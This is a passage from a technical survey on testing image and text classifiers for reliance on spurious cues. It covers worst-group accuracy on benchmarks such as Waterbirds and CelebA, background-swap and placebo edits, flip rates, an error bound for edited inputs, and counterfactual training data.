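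The improvement can still be a real reduction in reliance, because the model's output depends less on the background if the last layer gives less weight to background features. But the improvement depends on the data used to fit that layer. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* that retraining works mainly because the held-out set has a better balance of groups than the training set. When both sets had the same balance, retraining did no better than ordinary training. A developer who later refits the last layer on field data, in which the cue still predicts the label, may bring the reliance back.

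In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) repeated the procedure on Waterbirds and on photographs of skin lesions. In the skin training set, 46% of the benign lesions had a coloured patch on the skin nearby, and none of the malignant ones did. Le et al. created the missing group for the validation and test sets by pasting patches onto images of malignant lesions. The table gives the accuracy in each group.

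| Group | Ordinary training | Last layer retrained |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 99.6% | 95.6% |
| Landbird on water | 86.5% | 91.3% |
| Waterbird on land | 72.9% | 92.6% |
| Waterbird on water | 96.5% | 95.1% |
| Benign, with patch | 100.0% | 95.8% |
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Malignant, with patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |

For the birds, mean accuracy was 18 points higher in the two groups where the background suggests the right label than in the two where it suggests the wrong one. Retraining cut this difference to 3 points. For the skin lesions, the corresponding difference was 2.5 points before retraining and 2.6 after. The ordinary network did badly on malignant lesions with or without a patch, probably because malignant lesions were rare in training. Retraining mostly raised accuracy on malignant lesions and lowered it on benign ones.

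Le and colleagues report that worst-group accuracy on the skin data rose from 64.4% to 85.8%, but both figures are for the group that was worst before retraining. The lowest group accuracy after retraining was 77.7%. The patch still seems to matter, since the retrained network was 18 points more accurate on benign lesions with a patch than without one, and 13 points more accurate on malignant ones. Perhaps it could tell pasted patches from real ones and used each kind as a sign of the correct class. Some of the features it kept responded to the lesion when there was no patch and to the patch when there was one.

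### Scores that guided training or selection

Worst-group accuracy is a fairly independent check on a model if the developer did not use it to build that model. It is weaker evidence if the developer trained for it or used it to choose between models, because any change that raises accuracy in the listed groups can then improve the score, including a shifted threshold, a reversed cue or a memorised image. The extreme case is worst-group accuracy on the training data itself, which was 100% for a model that scored 41.1% on the CelebA test.

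The way a model is selected also affects its score, though less obviously. Sagawa and colleagues chose their settings and stopping points by worst-group accuracy on validation data, and many later researchers have done the same. This biases the score upward because of sampling error, and it can also favour a temporary stage of training. Izmailov and colleagues found that the worst-group accuracy of several robust methods declined late in training, although the features remained as good.

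In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) compared 20 methods on 12 data sets and measured how much the stopping rule matters. On six of the data sets, stopping at the highest overall validation accuracy gave a worst-group accuracy that was, on average, 15.0 points below the best available. On CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, the gap was 30.9 points. Stopping at the highest accuracy on the worst class, which requires no group labels, reduced the average gap to 1.8 points. The stopping point alone can therefore account for much of the difference between a poor score and a good one. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), models chosen by average validation accuracy relied heavily on the spurious cues and did badly on small groups.

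Even an untouched test set can't reveal a weakness that the training, validation and test sets all share, so the strongest evidence comes from images collected separately.

### Changes inside a group

Group DRO protects a model against changes in group sizes, but it assumes that the mix of examples within each group stays the same. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (Jo, Kim and Chae, 2025) tests a change in the mix within the smallest group. In its version of CelebA, no blond man in the training set wears glasses, and every blond man in the test set does. The definitions of the four groups do not change.

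| Method | Original CelebA | Changed CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| PDE (starts from a balanced set and gradually adds data) | 91.0% | 56.3% |
| Group DRO | 89.3% | 59.8% |
| Last-layer retraining | 80.7% | 50.3% |
| Jo and colleagues' method | 90.4% | 72.1% |

PDE had the highest score on the original data and lost 34.7 points. The shifted figures are less certain than the original ones, because few blond men in CelebA wear glasses and PDE's results varied widely between runs. But chance is unlikely to explain a fall of about 30 points for three different methods. The new training set also contains a new cue, because none of the men with glasses in it have blond hair. Group DRO cannot correct for this, because the training groups are not defined by glasses. Jo and colleagues' method, which also trains on slightly altered features and alters them more in smaller groups, lost 18 points.

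In a modified version of Waterbirds, the training group of waterbirds on land contained only waterfowl, such as mallards, and the test group contained only seabirds. PDE's score fell from 90.3% to 84.4%, but group DRO's appeared to improve, from 90.6% to 91.7%. This apparent improvement came from a mistake in the original data, which label three species of landbird (the western wood-pewee, eastern towhee and western meadowlark) as waterbirds. The modified test group happened to exclude them. With corrected labels, group DRO scored 94.1% on the original mix of species, so the change of species lowered its score by 2.4 points.

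These wrong labels also affect what the highest scores mean. Waterbirds has 11,788 photographs of 200 species, or about 59 per species, so the three mislabeled species make up roughly 7% of the photographs labeled "waterbird". A classifier that identified every bird correctly would score only about 93% on those photographs. If Izmailov and colleagues used the original labels, as was usual, their 97.2% means that the classifier had learned some of the mistakes, which are also in the training and validation sets.

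### Groups that are hard with or without the cue

Low accuracy in a group may have little to do with the cue. In *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) developed a measure of how much the cue contributes, after noticing that a method that works on one benchmark may not work on another. In the scores that Yang and colleagues had published, last-layer retraining was the best method on Waterbirds and the second worst on NICO++, a collection of 60 kinds of object in six settings such as grass, water and dim light. This reversal did not occur in Yang and colleagues' experiments without any group labels, where last-layer retraining came first on both.

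Bell and colleagues propose three tests of a benchmark:

- *ERM failure*: an ordinarily trained network should be more accurate in some groups than in others. They measure this by the standard deviation of its group accuracies.
- *Discriminative power*: different training methods should get different scores. They use the standard deviation of worst-group accuracy across methods.
- *Convergent validity*: the benchmark should agree best with benchmarks that pose a similar difficulty. They measure how quickly its agreement with other benchmarks falls as the difference in difficulty grows.

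For the last test they need a number for the difficulty that the cue causes. They train one network in the ordinary way (M_ERM) and an identical one with each example weighted in inverse proportion to the size of its group (M_RW). They then compare how well the two predict the correct labels Y from the inputs X in the worst test group:

K = log [ P(Y | X, M_RW) / P(Y | X, M_ERM) ].

If the reweighted network gives an image's correct label a probability of 0.8 and the ordinary network gives it 0.2, K for that image is log 4, or about 1.4. A high K means the network does much better when training discourages it from using the cue, while a K near zero means such training makes little difference.

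K behaved as intended on altered versions of Waterbirds. It rose when the correlation was strengthened or the birds were blurred with noise, and fell when the backgrounds were made noisy or replaced with grey. Two new benchmarks served as controls. Citybirds, a copy of Waterbirds with urban and rural backgrounds, had the same K as the original. A set of animals and plants from Asia and Europe, in which a network can hardly identify the continent from the picture, had a low K.

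| Benchmark | K | ERM failure | Discriminative power | Convergent validity | Best worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.6 | 13.9 | 0.34 | 87.8% |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 1.35 | 31.5 | 22.9 | 0.33 | 75.1% |
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.7 | 5.3 | 0.41 | 87.0% |
| Citybirds | 1.32 | 15.6 | 11.0 | 0.41 | 90.5% |
| CivilComments (online comments) | 1.00 | 19.4 | 8.1 | 0.30 | 72.5% |
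| CMNIST (coloured digits) | 0.80 | 35.7 | 22.5 | 0.24 | 71.1% |
| Animals and plants | 0.22 | 6.5 | 3.0 | −0.01 | 91.8% |
| MetaShift (cats and dogs) | 0.18 | 9.8 | 3.0 | 0.15 | 80.0% |
| ImageNetBG (objects on backgrounds) | −0.01 | 0.7 | 2.2 | 0.03 | 78.2% |
| MultiNLI (pairs of sentences) | −0.15 | 10.8 | 10.9 | −0.04 | 75.6% |
| NICO++ | −0.47 | 11.1 | – | – | 37.8% |

The two text benchmarks, CivilComments and MultiNLI, use a different network, so their K values cannot be compared with those of the other benchmarks. ImageNetBG failed all three tests. MultiNLI failed on convergent validity, as did the animals and plants.

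In NICO++, for example, the worst group is hard whether or not a model relies on the cue. The best method reached only 37.8% accuracy on that group, but K is negative, so discouraging reliance on the cue does not help. One possible reason, based on Yang and colleagues' figures, is that some combinations of object and setting have no training examples. On CelebA, by contrast, K is high, which suggests that the correlation between hair colour and gender causes much of the difficulty.

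Weighting by group also balances the classes, which can itself produce a high K. CheXpert and Waterbirds have almost the same K. When Yang and colleagues balanced only the classes, without group labels, worst-group accuracy on CheXpert rose from 41.7% to 73.7%, close to the 75.1% that Bell and colleagues' best method achieved with group labels. On Waterbirds, however, it rose only from 69.1% to 71.9%, far below the 87.0% achieved with group labels. The CheXpert problem therefore seems to be mostly that one class is rare. Comparing the group-weighted network with a class-weighted one, instead of an ordinary one, would better isolate the effect of the cue.

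A low K is not conclusive either, because it may partly reflect the choice of reference method. On MultiNLI, Sagawa and colleagues got a worst-group accuracy of 66.4% with ordinary training, 64.8% with weighting by group and 77.7% with group DRO. But Bell and colleagues got nearly the same K values across their benchmarks when they used group DRO, so the choice of method does not fully explain low values. K also describes a data set and a type of network, so it can help explain a low worst-group score but does not measure how much the developer's finished model relies on spurious features.

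Bell and colleagues suggest that developers compute K for their own data and adopt the method that does best on the benchmark whose K is closest to theirs. The evidence for this is weak. The approach matched or beat choosing by average score on five of eight data sets, but by 1.1 points at most, and it did worse by 7.7 points on MetaShift.

### One cue, two cues and larger models

A good score on one cue is also poor evidence about another. Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, tested 194 public models that match images with text. These models classify an image by comparing it with descriptions such as "a photo of a person with blonde hair". They were not trained on the benchmark, so nobody had tuned them for its groups. The CelebA benchmark has one cue, gender, and the UrbanCars benchmark has two, the background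 and a nearby object.

One model scored 86.0% on CelebA's worst group and 31.2% on UrbanCars' worst group, while another scored 87.0% and 84.8%. Larger models tended to be more accurate on ImageNet, a general object recognition benchmark, where the rank correlation between size and accuracy was 0.68. The correlation between size and worst-group accuracy was 0.48 on CelebA and 0.05 on UrbanCars. In 26 comparisons between models that differed only in size, the larger model scored 2.6 points higher on ImageNet on average, but its worst-group accuracy was 0.6 points lower on CelebA and 4.2 points lower on UrbanCars. The differences on UrbanCars were erratic, with the larger model scoring higher in 12 comparisons and lower in 13.

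The amount of training data predicted worst-group accuracy better than model size did, with a correlation of 0.41 on UrbanCars. Curating the data also seemed to help. Models trained on about two billion images averaged 78.7% if the images were curated and 54.1% if they were unfiltered.

Photographs of faces and pasted cars differ in many ways besides the number of cues, so a comparison within UrbanCars is more informative. The correlation between model size and accuracy was 0.52 where both cues suggested the right label, 0.49 where only the background was misleading, 0.25 where only the object was, and 0.16 where both were. Larger models thus seem to have more trouble with the misleading object than with the misleading background, and the number of cues may matter less than which cue it is. The correlation also depends on the descriptions used, and a different set raised it from 0.05 to 0.19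 on UrbanCars. The largest model had 3.6 billion parameters, so the trend may not extend to much larger ones.

### Reading a low score and a high score

A low score, measured on enough correctly labelled examples, shows that the model fails in that group. If the model is much less accurate on waterbirds over land than over water, and on landbirds over water than over land, the background is the likely cause. If its accuracy on malignant lesions is equally low with and without a patch, the patch probably isn't the cause. Accuracy far below chance is especially strong evidence of reliance on a cue when the model does well on the same class with the usual cue present, because guessing would be right about half the time.

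A high worst-group score means that the model is at least that accurate on every listed group, for data like the test data. It also limits how often the cue can decide the label. If the true accuracy is 97% for both waterbirds on land and landbirds on water, the background can have overridden the bird in at most 3% of those images. That rules out heavy reliance on this cue under test conditions. Weaker reliance, as in the 3-to-1 example, is still possible, as is reliance on a cue that nobody listed. Training that suppresses one cue can also strengthen the use of another.

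A model with a high worst-group score can still be wrong in most of its positive predictions. Yang and colleagues found that models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower worst-case precision (precision is the share of a model's predictions of a class that are correct). A model with 90% accuracy in every CelebA group would correctly label 162 of the 180 blond men in the test set as blond. It would also label about 754 of the 7,535 non-blond men as blond, so fewer than one in five of the men it labelled blond would actually be blond.

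## Testing a model by changing the cue

Worst-group accuracy compares different birds on different backgrounds. To test for reliance more directly, a tester can give the model the same bird on two backgrounds and compare the outputs. Feder, Keith and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing*, pose the underlying question for a classifier that reads patient records from several hospitals: would its prediction change if the hospital were different and the patient's true condition the same? Since each record comes from only one hospital, the tester has to create the other version:

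1. Take an input that the developer did not use for training, with its correct label.
2. Change the cue and leave the rest of the input alone.
3. Check that the cue really changed and that the correct label still holds. Drop the edit if either check fails, and count the dropped edits.
4. Run the model on both versions and record its label and score for each.
5. Make a *placebo edit* to the same input. This is the same kind of operation, but the cue keeps its value, as when one forest replaces another.
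6. Compare the effect of the real edits with the effect of the placebo edits.

The *validator* is the person or model that decides in step 3 whether the label is still correct. A *false accept* is an edit that the validator passed even though it changed the content that determines the label, for example by turning a gull into a crow. A good model should respond to that change, so false accepts can make a good model look as if it relies on the cue.

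### Flip rate, score change and spurious score

The *flip rate* is the share of accepted edits that change the model's predicted label. Some researchers also use the term for edits that change the correct label. In *Learning to Reason About Implicit Multimodal Harm* (2026), each edit turns a harmful example into a harmless one, so a perfect model would have a flip rate of 100%.

A low average flip rate can hide a few very unstable inputs. *Right Regions, Wrong Labels* (2026) counts how often models that label the regions of an image flip a region's label when only the context changes. It sorts the images by a risk score computed from the model's own outputs, and finds almost no flips in the low-risk images but many in the riskiest tenth. Models trained on balanced data had fewer flips than those trained on data with a 95% correlation.

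The *score change* can reveal reliance even when no label flips. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, define it as

Δ = z(x) − z(x without the cue),

where z is the model's score for the class that it predicted on the original input x. With several classes it is safer to use the gap between the predicted class and its nearest rival, because adding the same amount to every class's score changes no probability. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, averages the absolute change in such a gap. Without absolute values, edits that raise the score could cancel edits that lower it.

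For cues that point to one class, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, define a *spurious score*. They take inputs that lack the cue and that the model does not already assign to the cue's class j, and then add the cue:

spurious score = P(f(x with the cue) = j, given that f(x) ≠ j).

To test explanation methods on models whose reliance was known in advance, the researchers trained networks on images to which they had added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background as a cue for one class. In one data set, the tag appeared on the hand X-rays of all children who had not reached puberty. They called a network "spurious" if its score was above 0.85 for any of the cues, and "normal" if it was below 0.1 for every cue and class.

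These thresholds identify clear cases, but a spurious score below 0.1 does not establish invariance. In the 3-to-1 model from earlier, the flip rate and the spurious score are both zero, although changing the background moves every score the model outputs by 2.

### Swapping backgrounds

In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) tested background swaps on nine broad ImageNet classes, such as dogs, insects and vehicles, with 450 test images per class. They cut out each object and pasted it onto a background from another image, either of the same class or of a random class. The same-class swap is the placebo, because it involves the same cutting and pasting but the background still matches the object's class. The table shows the accuracy of two ResNet-50 networks.

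| Test images | Trained on all of ImageNet | Trained on the nine classes |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 96.2% | 96.3% |
| Background from the same class | 82.3% | 89.9% |
| Background from a random class | 76.3% | 75.6% |

The two networks are equally accurate on the original images, but the one trained on the nine classes relies on the background much more. Random backgrounds lower its accuracy by 20.7 points and the other network's by 19.9, so without the placebo the two would seem to rely on the background about equally. Same-class backgrounds, which serve as the placebo, lower accuracy by 6.4 and 13.9 points respectively. The remaining falls, which depend on what the background suggests, are 14.3 and 6.0 points.

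The result also depends on which backgrounds the tester tries, and an average over random backgrounds is a poor guide to the result on the worst one. For 87.5% of the objects, Xiao and colleagues found at least one background that made a classifier predict the background's class.

Alavi measured flip rates on Waterbirds by keeping each bird's pixels and replacing everything else with a new scene.

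| Training method | Worst-group accuracy | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.1% | 13.1% |
| Just Train Twice (retrains with extra weight on early mistakes) | 80.6% | 12.9% |
| Group DRO | 86.3% | 9.6% |
| Last-layer retraining | 92.2% | 8.4% |
| Training on swapped backgrounds | 94.0% | 1.5% |

The last two methods have similar worst-group accuracies but very different flip rates. After last-layer retraining, accuracy was between 92.2% and 94.2% in all four groups, so accuracy alone would show almost no effect of the background. Yet swapping the background changed one prediction in twelve. Group accuracies can be this close if the swaps correct about as many mistakes as they cause. Just Train Twice raised worst-group accuracy by 6.5 points and left the flip rate almost unchanged.

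Some of the 8.4% could be a response to pasting in general, since there is no placebo flip rate to compare it with. The rate also depends on how the tester picks the new scene. In Alavi's library of swaps, the new scene's type is random, so about half the swaps replace land with land or water with water. This mix will give a lower flip rate than swaps that always exchange land and water.

### Choosing the placebo

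A placebo edit is a poor comparison if it changes the input much less than the real edit does. In one series of tests, Alavi used the images with the highest and lowest scores for their class. Almost any large edit moves such extreme scores towards the middle, whether or not the cue matters. Alavi first compared the real edits with small changes in brightness and sharpness. By that standard, 14 of 64 other placebo edits also counted as evidence of reliance, although they only replaced a background with another of the same type, moved a watermark, or swapped an object for a similar one.

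When Alavi required each edit to have a larger effect than a placebo of the same kind, none of the 64 placebo edits passed, and all 34 real edits from the first round still passed. Alavi chose this rule after seeing the first results, but the reason for it applies beyond this case. The placebo should use the same images as the real edit and disturb them just as much.

### Adding disease to chest X-rays

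For many cues, testers cannot cut out the core feature and paste it elsewhere, so they use image generators. *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2025) describes a generator that adds a finding to a real chest X-ray according to a written prompt. The cue in their test is a second disease. A model should not raise its estimate that a patient has a hernia just because the patient also has fluid in the lungs (pulmonary oedema).

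A radiologist and a radiology resident each judged 400 edited images without seeing the prompts. They found 93% of the images realistic. The requested finding was present in 89% to 99% of the edits for six findings, but in only 76% for emphysema and 70% for lung nodules, so Cooke and colleagues dropped those two. The generator also added things nobody had requested. An enlarged heart appeared in 92% of the images with added oedema and in 35% to 50% of the images for each of the other findings.

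They then started with X-rays that had no reported finding, made six edited versions of each, and ran four existing diagnostic models on them. Adding one finding changed all four models' estimates for the others. In Ark+, which seemed the least affected, adding a lung mass raised the estimates for all findings by 20 to 58 percentile points.

Some of these increases may be correct. If the generator enlarged the heart while adding a lung mass, the model should raise its estimate for an enlarged heart. Such a change does not readily explain the higher estimates for hernia, but traces left by the generator might. Two of the models tended to report oedema on edited images whichever finding the generator had added. Cooke and colleagues compared edited images with untouched originals, so their test cannot separate the effect of the added disease from the effect of the editing itself. They acknowledge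 that the edits may include changes that human readers cannot see, and that they showed the readers no real X-rays for comparison.

A suitable placebo would be the same X-ray, run through the generator with a prompt describing what it already showed. Alavi used this kind of placebo for generated backgrounds. Such placebos still need checking, because Alavi's changed the detected type of background in up to 23% of cases.

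### Edits that fail or look artificial

A model can pass the test just because the edits failed. Alavi used an image generator to make edits proposed by an automatic search. A vision-language model, which takes both images and text, served as the validator and also checked whether the generator had made the requested change. On three data sets, only 14% to 43% of the accepted edits changed the background type, according to separate detectors. These figures understate the generator's success, because some edits, such as adding a sailboat, were not meant to turn land into water. But in a pilot where the Waterbirds edits were all background swaps, the validator marked 92.5% of the changes as made, while only 53% of the accepted images had the requested background.

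Failed edits lower the measured flip rate. Suppose a complete background swap flips 13.1% of an ordinarily trained network's predictions, but only 17% of the generated swaps work and the rest have no effect. The measured flip rate would be 0.17 × 13.1%, or 2.2%, and the network would look almost as good as the one trained on swapped backgrounds. The tester should have a person or a detector that played no part in making the edits check whether each one changed the cue, and exclude the failures before computing the rate.

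It also matters to check that the label still fits the edited image. When Alavi let one generator redraw whole images, the generator altered the bird or car in 75% to 81% of them. The validator still accepted many of these, and 39% to 81% of the accepted edits were false accepts. Editing only the area outside the object reduced the false accepts in the sample to zero.

A model may also fail to respond to an edited cue even though it relies on the real one. For example, a network that relies on the metal tokens in real X-rays might ignore a tag drawn on a computer, and so pass the test. Le and colleagues' skin-lesion network may likewise have treated pasted patches differently from real ones. Removing a cue can go wrong too, since a black rectangle over the token may act as a new marker. Wang and Lu exclude edits that fail, noticeably change other content, or leave conspicuous traces, but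 a network may react to traces that people overlook.

The tester can check the edits on a positive control, a model deliberately trained to use the cue. If the edits rarely change this model's predictions, they are too weak to show that another model does not rely on the cue. The positive control should learn from real examples of the cue. If the same program draws the tags for its training images and for the test, a change in its predictions shows only that it recognises drawn tags.

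### Cues that cover for one another

Even perfect edits can miss reliance if the tester changes one cue at a time. Consider a model with

score = 3 × core + 2 × cue A + 2 × cue B,

where all three features are +1 for a typical waterbird. Its score is 7. Reversing either cue lowers the score to 3, which still means "waterbird", but reversing both lowers it to −1 and changes the answer. On such birds the flip rate is zero for each cue alone and 100% for the two together.

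The ordinarily trained network in Alavi's UrbanCars experiment behaved similarly. Its accuracy was lower than on images composed like the training set by 8.3 points when only the background was misleading, 10.1 points when only the nearby object was, and 61.4 points when both were.

Alavi also trained a network to distinguish cats from dogs in small images with eight artificial cues, including a coloured border, a tint and a corner patch. Each cue matched the label in 95% of the training images. The network classified 99.9% of ordinary test images correctly, but got every image wrong when all eight cues were reversed. Randomising any one cue changed at most 1.3% of its predictions, because the other seven outweighed it.

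Alavi ran two versions of a procedure that tests each cue, retrains the network on images in which the detected cues are randomized, and tests again. The version that used flip rates found no cues in three of five runs, one cue in another, and all eight in the remaining run. The version that used score changes found all eight cues in every run, within two or three rounds.

This reliance can be almost as hard to see in probabilities as in labels. If the score in the two-cue example is a log-odds, reversing one cue lowers the probability of "waterbird" from 99.9% to 95.3%. That drop is within the 0.05 tolerance suggested earlier for a single background swap, but reversing both cues lowers the probability to 27%. A tester who suspects redundant cues should therefore measure changes in the raw score.

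Raw scores, however, have no fixed scale. In Alavi's early runs, the scale varied about fivefold between networks that differed only in their random starting point, so a change of 2 may be large for one network and small for another. Comparison with placebo edits helps, but with enough images even a trivial difference from the placebo becomes statistically significant, so the tester still has to decide how large a change matters.

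The most direct remedy is to reverse several cues at once. Eight two-valued cues have 256 combinations, but the tester may not need to run them all. In a similar experiment with four cues, Alavi predicted the network's accuracy on each combination by adding up, for each image, the score changes that each cue caused on its own. The predictions explained 99.6% of the variation in accuracy. Alavi had drawn these cues separately and made them independent of one another given the label, so the effects of real cues may not add up as closely. The score changes can at least suggest which combinations to test.

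### An error bound that allows for bad edits

Flip rates can also limit how high the error rate on edited inputs could be. If an edit leaves the correct label unchanged, the model can be wrong on the edited input only if it was wrong on the original or its prediction changed. The error rate on valid edits is therefore at most the error rate on the originals plus the flip rate on those edits.

The tester doesn't know the exact flip rate on valid edits, because some accepted edits are false accepts. In the worst case, none of the false accepts changed a prediction, and the flip rate on valid edits equals the observed flip rate divided by the share of accepted edits that are valid. Checking the labels of a random sample of accepted edits gives an estimate of that share.

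Alavi turns this argument into a bound by adding a margin for sampling error. For one edit type, with n ordinary inputs and n accepted edits, the bound is

error on valid edits ≤ e + s + (g + s) / (1 − d), where s = √(ln(3/α) / (2n)).

Here e is the measured error rate on ordinary inputs, g is the measured flip rate, and d is an upper limit on the share of false accepts, computed with the exact Clopper–Pearson method. The bound holds with probability at least 1 − α. The 3 appears because the calculation divides the permitted risk α equally among the three estimates. If there are several edit types, the tester divides the risk further and uses the type with the largest final term.

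Suppose a model has a 2% error rate on 5,000 test images and a 1% flip rate on 5,000 accepted edits, and an audit of 50 edits finds no fault. For 95% confidence, α is 0.05:

- The sampling margin s is √(ln 60 / 10,000), or 2.02 percentage points.
- The upper limit d is 1 − (0.05/3)^(1/50), or 7.86%.
- The bound is 2% + 2.02% + (1% + 2.02%) / 0.9214, or about 7.3%.

Without any allowance for sampling or false accepts, the sum would be 3%. Most of the difference comes from the two sampling margins, which use a formula that is valid for any error rate but looser than necessary for low ones. A tester needs only an upper limit on each rate, so using Clopper–Pearson limits for all three would give a bound of about 3.9%. Alavi's bounds were also loose. On Waterbirds images with watermarks as a second cue, they were 7.8% to 8.9%, while the measured error was 1.6% to 1.8%.

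The bound depends on several assumptions:

- The inputs behind the valid accepted edits must be a fair sample of ordinary inputs. In other words, the validator must not favour easy ones.
- The auditors must make no mistakes.
- The tester must use independent examples, with at most one edit per original, that played no part in training the model or choosing the edits.

The assumption about the validator is the hardest to check. In one of Alavi's simulations, the validator rejected 90% of the valid edits that changed the model's prediction, and the bound failed in 98% of the trials. When the validator rejected half of them, the bound never failed, but only because it was loose. A validator that relies on the same cue as the model could behave like this, because it might reject a correct image of a waterbird in a forest. The tester should therefore audit a sample of the rejected edits too.

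Failed edits are a subtler problem, because an edit that changes nothing is still valid by this definition. If most of the background swaps fail, the bound still holds, but it mainly describes the model's accuracy on nearly unchanged images. The auditors therefore need to check that the cue has changed, as well as checking the label.

The bound also does not cover cues outside the list of edits, and the error rate can still be high in the groups where the cue is reversed. About 22% of the birds in the Waterbirds test set are waterbirds. If the edits give every bird a land or water background at random, waterbirds on land make up about 11% of the edited images. A model with an overall error rate of 7.3% could then be wrong about 66% of them. A tester can apply the same argument to waterbirds alone, with edits that always move them to land, but needs a large sample of waterbirds to get a useful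 bound.

The bound also does not cover combined edits. One of Alavi's simulated models had an error rate of 8.5% on ordinary inputs. Reversing one cue changed 24% of its predictions, and reversing another changed 19.5%. When both cues were reversed, the model was wrong on every input, although the three figures add up to only 52%.

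## Training on altered data as evidence

Developers also cite altered training data as evidence. If they gave every training image a random background, the background no longer predicted the label, so using it would not have improved the model's training accuracy. This argument holds only if the edits broke the link between background and label, left the core feature intact, and left no other spurious cue for the model to use.

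### Changing the cue or changing the core

Altered data can break the link between the cue and the label in two ways. *Invariance data* change the cue and keep the label, for example by placing the same gull, still labeled "waterbird", on a random background. *Counterfactual data* change the core feature and the label with it, for example by removing the gull from the lake so that the image no longer counts as a waterbird. Many papers call both kinds counterfactual.

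Chang, Adam and Goldenberg (2021), in *Towards Robust Classification Model by Counterfactual and Invariant Data Generation*, tried both on images in which people had marked the object. To make invariance data, they kept the object and replaced or altered everything else. To make counterfactual data, they cut out the object, filled the hole, and added the loss

−log(1 − P(y | x′)),

where x′ is the image without the object and y is its old label. This loss is small when the model gives the old label a low probability. With only two classes, it amounts to labeling the empty lake "landbird", so each lake appears once with each label.

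On Waterbirds they measured accuracy separately for the usual and the unusual backgrounds.

| Added to the original training images | Usual background | Unusual background |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 98.4% | 76.1% |
| Bird kept, background replaced with noise | 98.4% | 80.7% |
| Bird removed, hole filled by an image generator | 95.2% | 85.6% |
| Both of these | 94.8% | 89.6% |
| Bird removed, hole filled with shuffled pixels | 98.1% | 71.7% |
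| Bird kept, background altered to fool the model | 98.2% | 69.3% |

The last two recipes made performance worse overall. Perhaps the network learned that a patch of shuffled pixels meant the bird had been removed, and still associated lakes with waterbirds and forests with landbirds. The right-hand column pools landbirds on water with the much smaller group of waterbirds on land, so it isn't worst-group accuracy.

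Higher accuracy on unusual backgrounds does not always mean less reliance on backgrounds. Using Xiao and colleagues' nine ImageNet classes, Chang and colleagues gave each object a background from another class and measured how much this raised the network's predicted probability of that class. The probability rose by 10.1 points after ordinary training, 9.2 after invariance training with shuffled backgrounds, and 7.4 after counterfactual training with generated infill. Yet the invariance-trained network was more accurate on these images than the counterfactually trained one, at 53.3% against 50.0%. It seems to have become better at recognising objects without becoming much less sensitive to backgrounds.

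Standard augmentation, such as rotating or rescaling images, does not break the link between a spurious feature and the label. Reddy, Bachu and colleagues (2023) point out in *On Counterfactual Data Augmentation Under Confounding* that rotation can't separate an object's shape from its colour. CutMix, which pastes a patch of one image into another, doesn't break the link either, because each patch keeps its original combination of features. In *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, Roder and Schweighofer (2026) trained a network on Waterbirds with CutMix, blended images and random colour changes. Its worst-group accuracy was 74.3%, against 74.9% with only light augmentation. When they removed all birds on unusual backgrounds from the training set, heavy augmentation lowered worst-group accuracy from 33.4% to 15.9%. A developer who reports only "strong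 data augmentation" has therefore given no evidence that the model does not rely on the background.

Roder and Schweighofer's own method, AutoBackSwap, automates the background swap:

1. Mark by hand which squares of a 16 × 16 grid contain the bird in 287 images, and train a small network to find the bird in the rest.
2. Cut out each bird and let an image generator fill the hole, which gives a complete background.
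3. During training, paste each bird, slightly moved, rotated or resized, onto a randomly chosen background.

With no unusual backgrounds in the original training set, this method reached a worst-group accuracy of 92.2%. Group DRO, which needs examples from every group, reached 27.6%, and Chang and colleagues' method reached 79.1% even with exact outlines of the birds. Accuracy depended more on how well the birds were cut out than on how the holes were filled. Masks that cut off the edges of the bird lowered accuracy sharply, while masks that included some of the old background lowered it only slightly. Filling the holes with scrambled pixels or an average colour lowered it by only about two points.

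### Edits that change only part of the core

Much of the work on counterfactual data concerns text, where people rewrite a sentence just enough to change its label. The results have been mixed, and Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, use a linear model to explain why. In their model, the label y is +1 or −1, each feature varies around a mean that changes sign with the label, and the predictor is a least-squares regression. When trained on unedited data, the predictor gives weight to both the core features and the cue, because both predict y.

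A complete edit moves every core feature to its mean for the other class, leaves the cue unchanged, and reverses the label. Each value of the cue then occurs equally often with both labels, so the predictor's weight on the cue falls to zero. But if the editor changes only some of the core features, the values of the unchanged ones also occur equally often with both labels, and their weights fall to zero too.

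Whether incomplete edits still help depends on how much of the core they change. Suppose that all variances are 1, that the squared means of the core features sum to 1, as do those of the cue, and that the edited core features account for a share a of their sum. On test data where the cue is unrelated to the label, the mean squared difference from the ideal cue-free predictor is 1/6 without edits and

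(1 − a) / (2(1 + a))

with them. Editing therefore does harm when a is below 0.5. Joshi and He give the threshold as 0.767, but under the assumptions they list, the two errors are equal at 0.5.

Joshi and He found the same problem in real text. The task was to decide whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it, or does neither. If editors always create a contradiction by changing the verb, such as from "eating" to "drinking", a model may learn to rely only on verbs and miss a change from two children to three. Joshi and He sorted human edits by type and trained a language model on 700 original pairs plus 700 edits of a single type. The table compares this model's accuracy on several types of edit with that of a model trained on 1,400 unedited pairs.

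| Training data | Tested on replaced words | Inserted words | Changed quantities | Changed negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 75.2% | 74.9% | 74.4% | 69.3% |
| Replaced words | 79.7% | 68.6% | 69.9% | 66.0% |
| Inserted words | 67.8% | 79.3% | 66.3% | 55.0% |
| Replaced phrases | 77.1% | 76.4% | 71.3% | 66.8% |

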